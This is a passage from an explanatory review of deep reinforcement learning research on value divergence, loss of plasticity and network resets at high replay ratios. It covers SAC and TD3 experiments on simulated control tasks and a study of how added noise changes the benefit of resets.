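With this change, the agent began to improve immediately after 100,000 updates on the first 1,000 samples, and its value estimates had a plausible scale. The researchers then tested the method in ordinary training on a standard set of control tasks, with ten runs each. With 8 updates per step and no resets, it matched the mean and interquartile mean of ordinary SAC with 32 updates per step and resets.

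It also learned to control a simulated dog at one update per step, whereas ordinary SAC with resets did no better than acting at random. A reset helps only if the agent can learn something useful before the next reset.

Other problems remained at 32 updates per step, where the method did slightly worse than at 8. Resetting only the actor recovered much of the lost performance, and resetting the critic too gave the best mean and interquartile mean of all the versions. In a hopping task, the remaining problem seems to have been underestimation, since the agent beat ordinary SAC with resets when it used one critic's estimate instead of the lower of two.

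These results suggest that value divergence is a major cause of failure at high replay ratios. They don't fully separate its effects from those of lost plasticity, because limiting the features may also keep the network easier to train. Divergence also doesn't always start early. On a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per step, it began at different times in different runs, so Hussing and colleagues suspect that poor coverage of states and actions matters more than the age of the data.

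### Why a network recovers differently from a table

An early error in a table of values can last because the learning rate shrinks, but the table remains as easy to change as ever. A fresh table given the same experiences in the same order, with the same learning rates, would end up with the same errors.

SAC's learning rate doesn't shrink, yet the over-trained network failed to learn from data that a fresh network learned from quickly. Early training had changed the parameters that determine how the over-trained network responds to later updates.

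Inflated values can nevertheless last a long time in a network that learns perfectly well, because its targets contain the same error, as they do in a table. SAC's target network moves a fraction τ of the way towards the main network after each update. Suppose the target network overestimates every value by e, and the main network always fits its targets exactly. The main network's excess is then γe, and the target network's next excess is approximately

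$$(1-\tau)e+\tau\gamma e=\big(1-\tau(1-\gamma)\big)e.$$

With the settings of Hussing and colleagues (τ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99), each update removes 0.005% of the excess, so halving it takes about 13,900 updates and reducing it a hundredfold takes about 92,000. Slow recovery is therefore not enough to show that a network has lost plasticity. A reset immediately removes both the inflated values from the targets and any damage to the network.

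### Wrong values for untried actions

In a follow-up, *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured how well a critic values actions that are not in its buffer. They trained a TD3 agent, using a network designed to prevent divergence, to make the simulated dog walk. They held out 5% of the transitions from training, then used the simulator to find what would have happened if the current policy had acted in those states.

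The critic's error was higher on held-out transitions than on the training data, a sign of ordinary overfitting, and higher still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also grew as the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 and 16, and severe early overestimation faded slowly even as new data arrived.

The remedy was to replace 5% of each batch with transitions generated by a learned model of the environment, using the current policy's actions. The early overestimation disappeared, and higher replay ratios no longer reduced performance. When the model used random actions instead, performance fell almost to the level without model data. The improvement therefore depended on data about the actions used in the critic's targets.

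Resets barely improved this method, and the researchers found no evidence that it had a primacy bias on these tasks. They leave open whether other tasks or networks behave differently.

### Failures without overestimation

Nikishin and colleagues describe a failure that overestimation can't explain, because the agent's values collapsed instead of exploding. The agent had to swing up a pole and got a reward only when it succeeded. About 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal, but the critic never learned anything useful from them. With resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy.

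Networks can also fail long after a successful start. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) tested agents on a simulated ant over 400 million steps in a setting designed for continual learning. An agent with the ordinary Adam optimizer peaked at a score of 8,034 but finished at −1,921. An agent with partial resets peaked at 8,380 and finished at 7,494. Poor early learning can't explain the first agent's collapse, because it had already learned the task well. The result fits loss of plasticity, although scores alone don't rule out late value divergence.

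According to *AltNet* (2025), researchers still don't know exactly what causes loss of plasticity, which makes it hard to establish directly whether a network has lost it. Overfitting has less independent support as an explanation. The errors on held-out data show that it occurs, but experiments by Hussing and colleagues suggest it isn't the main reason for failure after heavy over-training.

### Training harder without losing everything

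After a full reset, a real robot would have to act almost at random again, which can be expensive or dangerous. *AltNet* describes Reset Deep Ensembles, a method that reduces the disruption by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that higher replay ratios produced larger spikes in the parameters and required more frequent resets. But a reset can also destroy useful structure, and the lost performance may not return.

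Resets still allow the most updates per step. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists a method that uses resets to reach 128 updates per step, while combining batch and weight normalization scales reliably to five without resets.

*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) points out that resets leave the data unbalanced. A new network trains equally often on all transitions from before the reset, but has fewer chances to train on later ones. The paper's method therefore samples old transitions less often and expands the network during training. In a stochastic environment, giving old data less weight also makes the estimates noisier.

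### Almost no luck in the test tasks

Most of this evidence comes from environments with very little randomness. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain in *DeepMind Control Suite* that the next state and reward in the standard control tasks are fixed functions of the current state and action. Only the starting state varies. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023) measured the spread of next states in tasks that use the same physics engine, MuJoCo, and found the tasks effectively deterministic.

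Most Atari games are deterministic too, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). That paper introduced sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, to make the games less predictable. The Atari benchmark that Nikishin and colleagues used doesn't include sticky actions. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) tested agents that use resets on 55 games with sticky actions, but at only one level of randomness, so its results can't show whether resets matter more when outcomes are noisier.

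The early data in these experiments were unrepresentative because the agent had seen few states and acted badly, not because its actions had unusually good outcomes. The results therefore don't show that a few lucky catches would have a lasting effect on the boat's network. If the network fitted its whole buffer, it would average the lucky catches with all later ones. Over-training on the lucky catches might prevent this averaging, but that can't be tested in a deterministic task.

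Nikishin and colleagues varied how many real rewards each target includes before the agent uses an estimate for the rest. Longer targets are noisier, partly because they include more of the agent's own random choices. For SPR, resets made no difference with three rewards per target but improved the score by up to 40% with twenty. This suggests that noise makes resets more useful, but longer targets also depend more on how older policies behaved, which could also explain the difference.

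### Adding noise on purpose

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tested the effect of noise directly in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. Random errors that average to zero should cancel out if the agent gives early and late samples equal weight. But if loss of plasticity gives early samples more influence, methods that preserve plasticity should help more as noise increases.

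They trained SAC on three control tasks for a million steps, with resets, layer normalization, both or neither, and five runs per setting. They added noise either to what the agent observed or to its actions, and tried 1, 4 and 8 updates per step. To measure plasticity, they shifted the critic's current outputs by random amounts and trained a copy of it to match the shifted values for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes:

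$$\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

Across all three tasks combined, the relative advantage of resets over plain SAC grew as observation noise increased. The gains came from the two harder tasks but were uneven. On the humanoid task, all four versions performed about equally at the highest noise level. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalization at every level of observation noise.

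Noise in the actions is closer to a stochastic environment, because the same chosen action can lead to different next states. Resets still had an advantage with action noise, but the advantage didn't grow as the noise increased. The prediction therefore held only for noise that hid the true state from the agent.

Critics lost the most plasticity early in training, and observation noise made this worse on the harder tasks. On the easiest task, noise instead helped the critic stay plastic, perhaps by stopping the agent from settling too soon on simple behaviour.

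The most severe failures involved diverging values. Plain SAC never recovered from this divergence on the four-legged running task with the highest observation noise. On the humanoid task, there was no comparable overestimation, and the methods differed less. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy settings, keeping the values stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples.

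The study did not directly verify that early noisy samples had more influence than later ones. Its noise consisted of many disturbances that averaged zero, with no rare, large rewards like a winning roulette bet. The simulator's physics were deterministic, and the study identifies random transitions within the simulation as an important next test.
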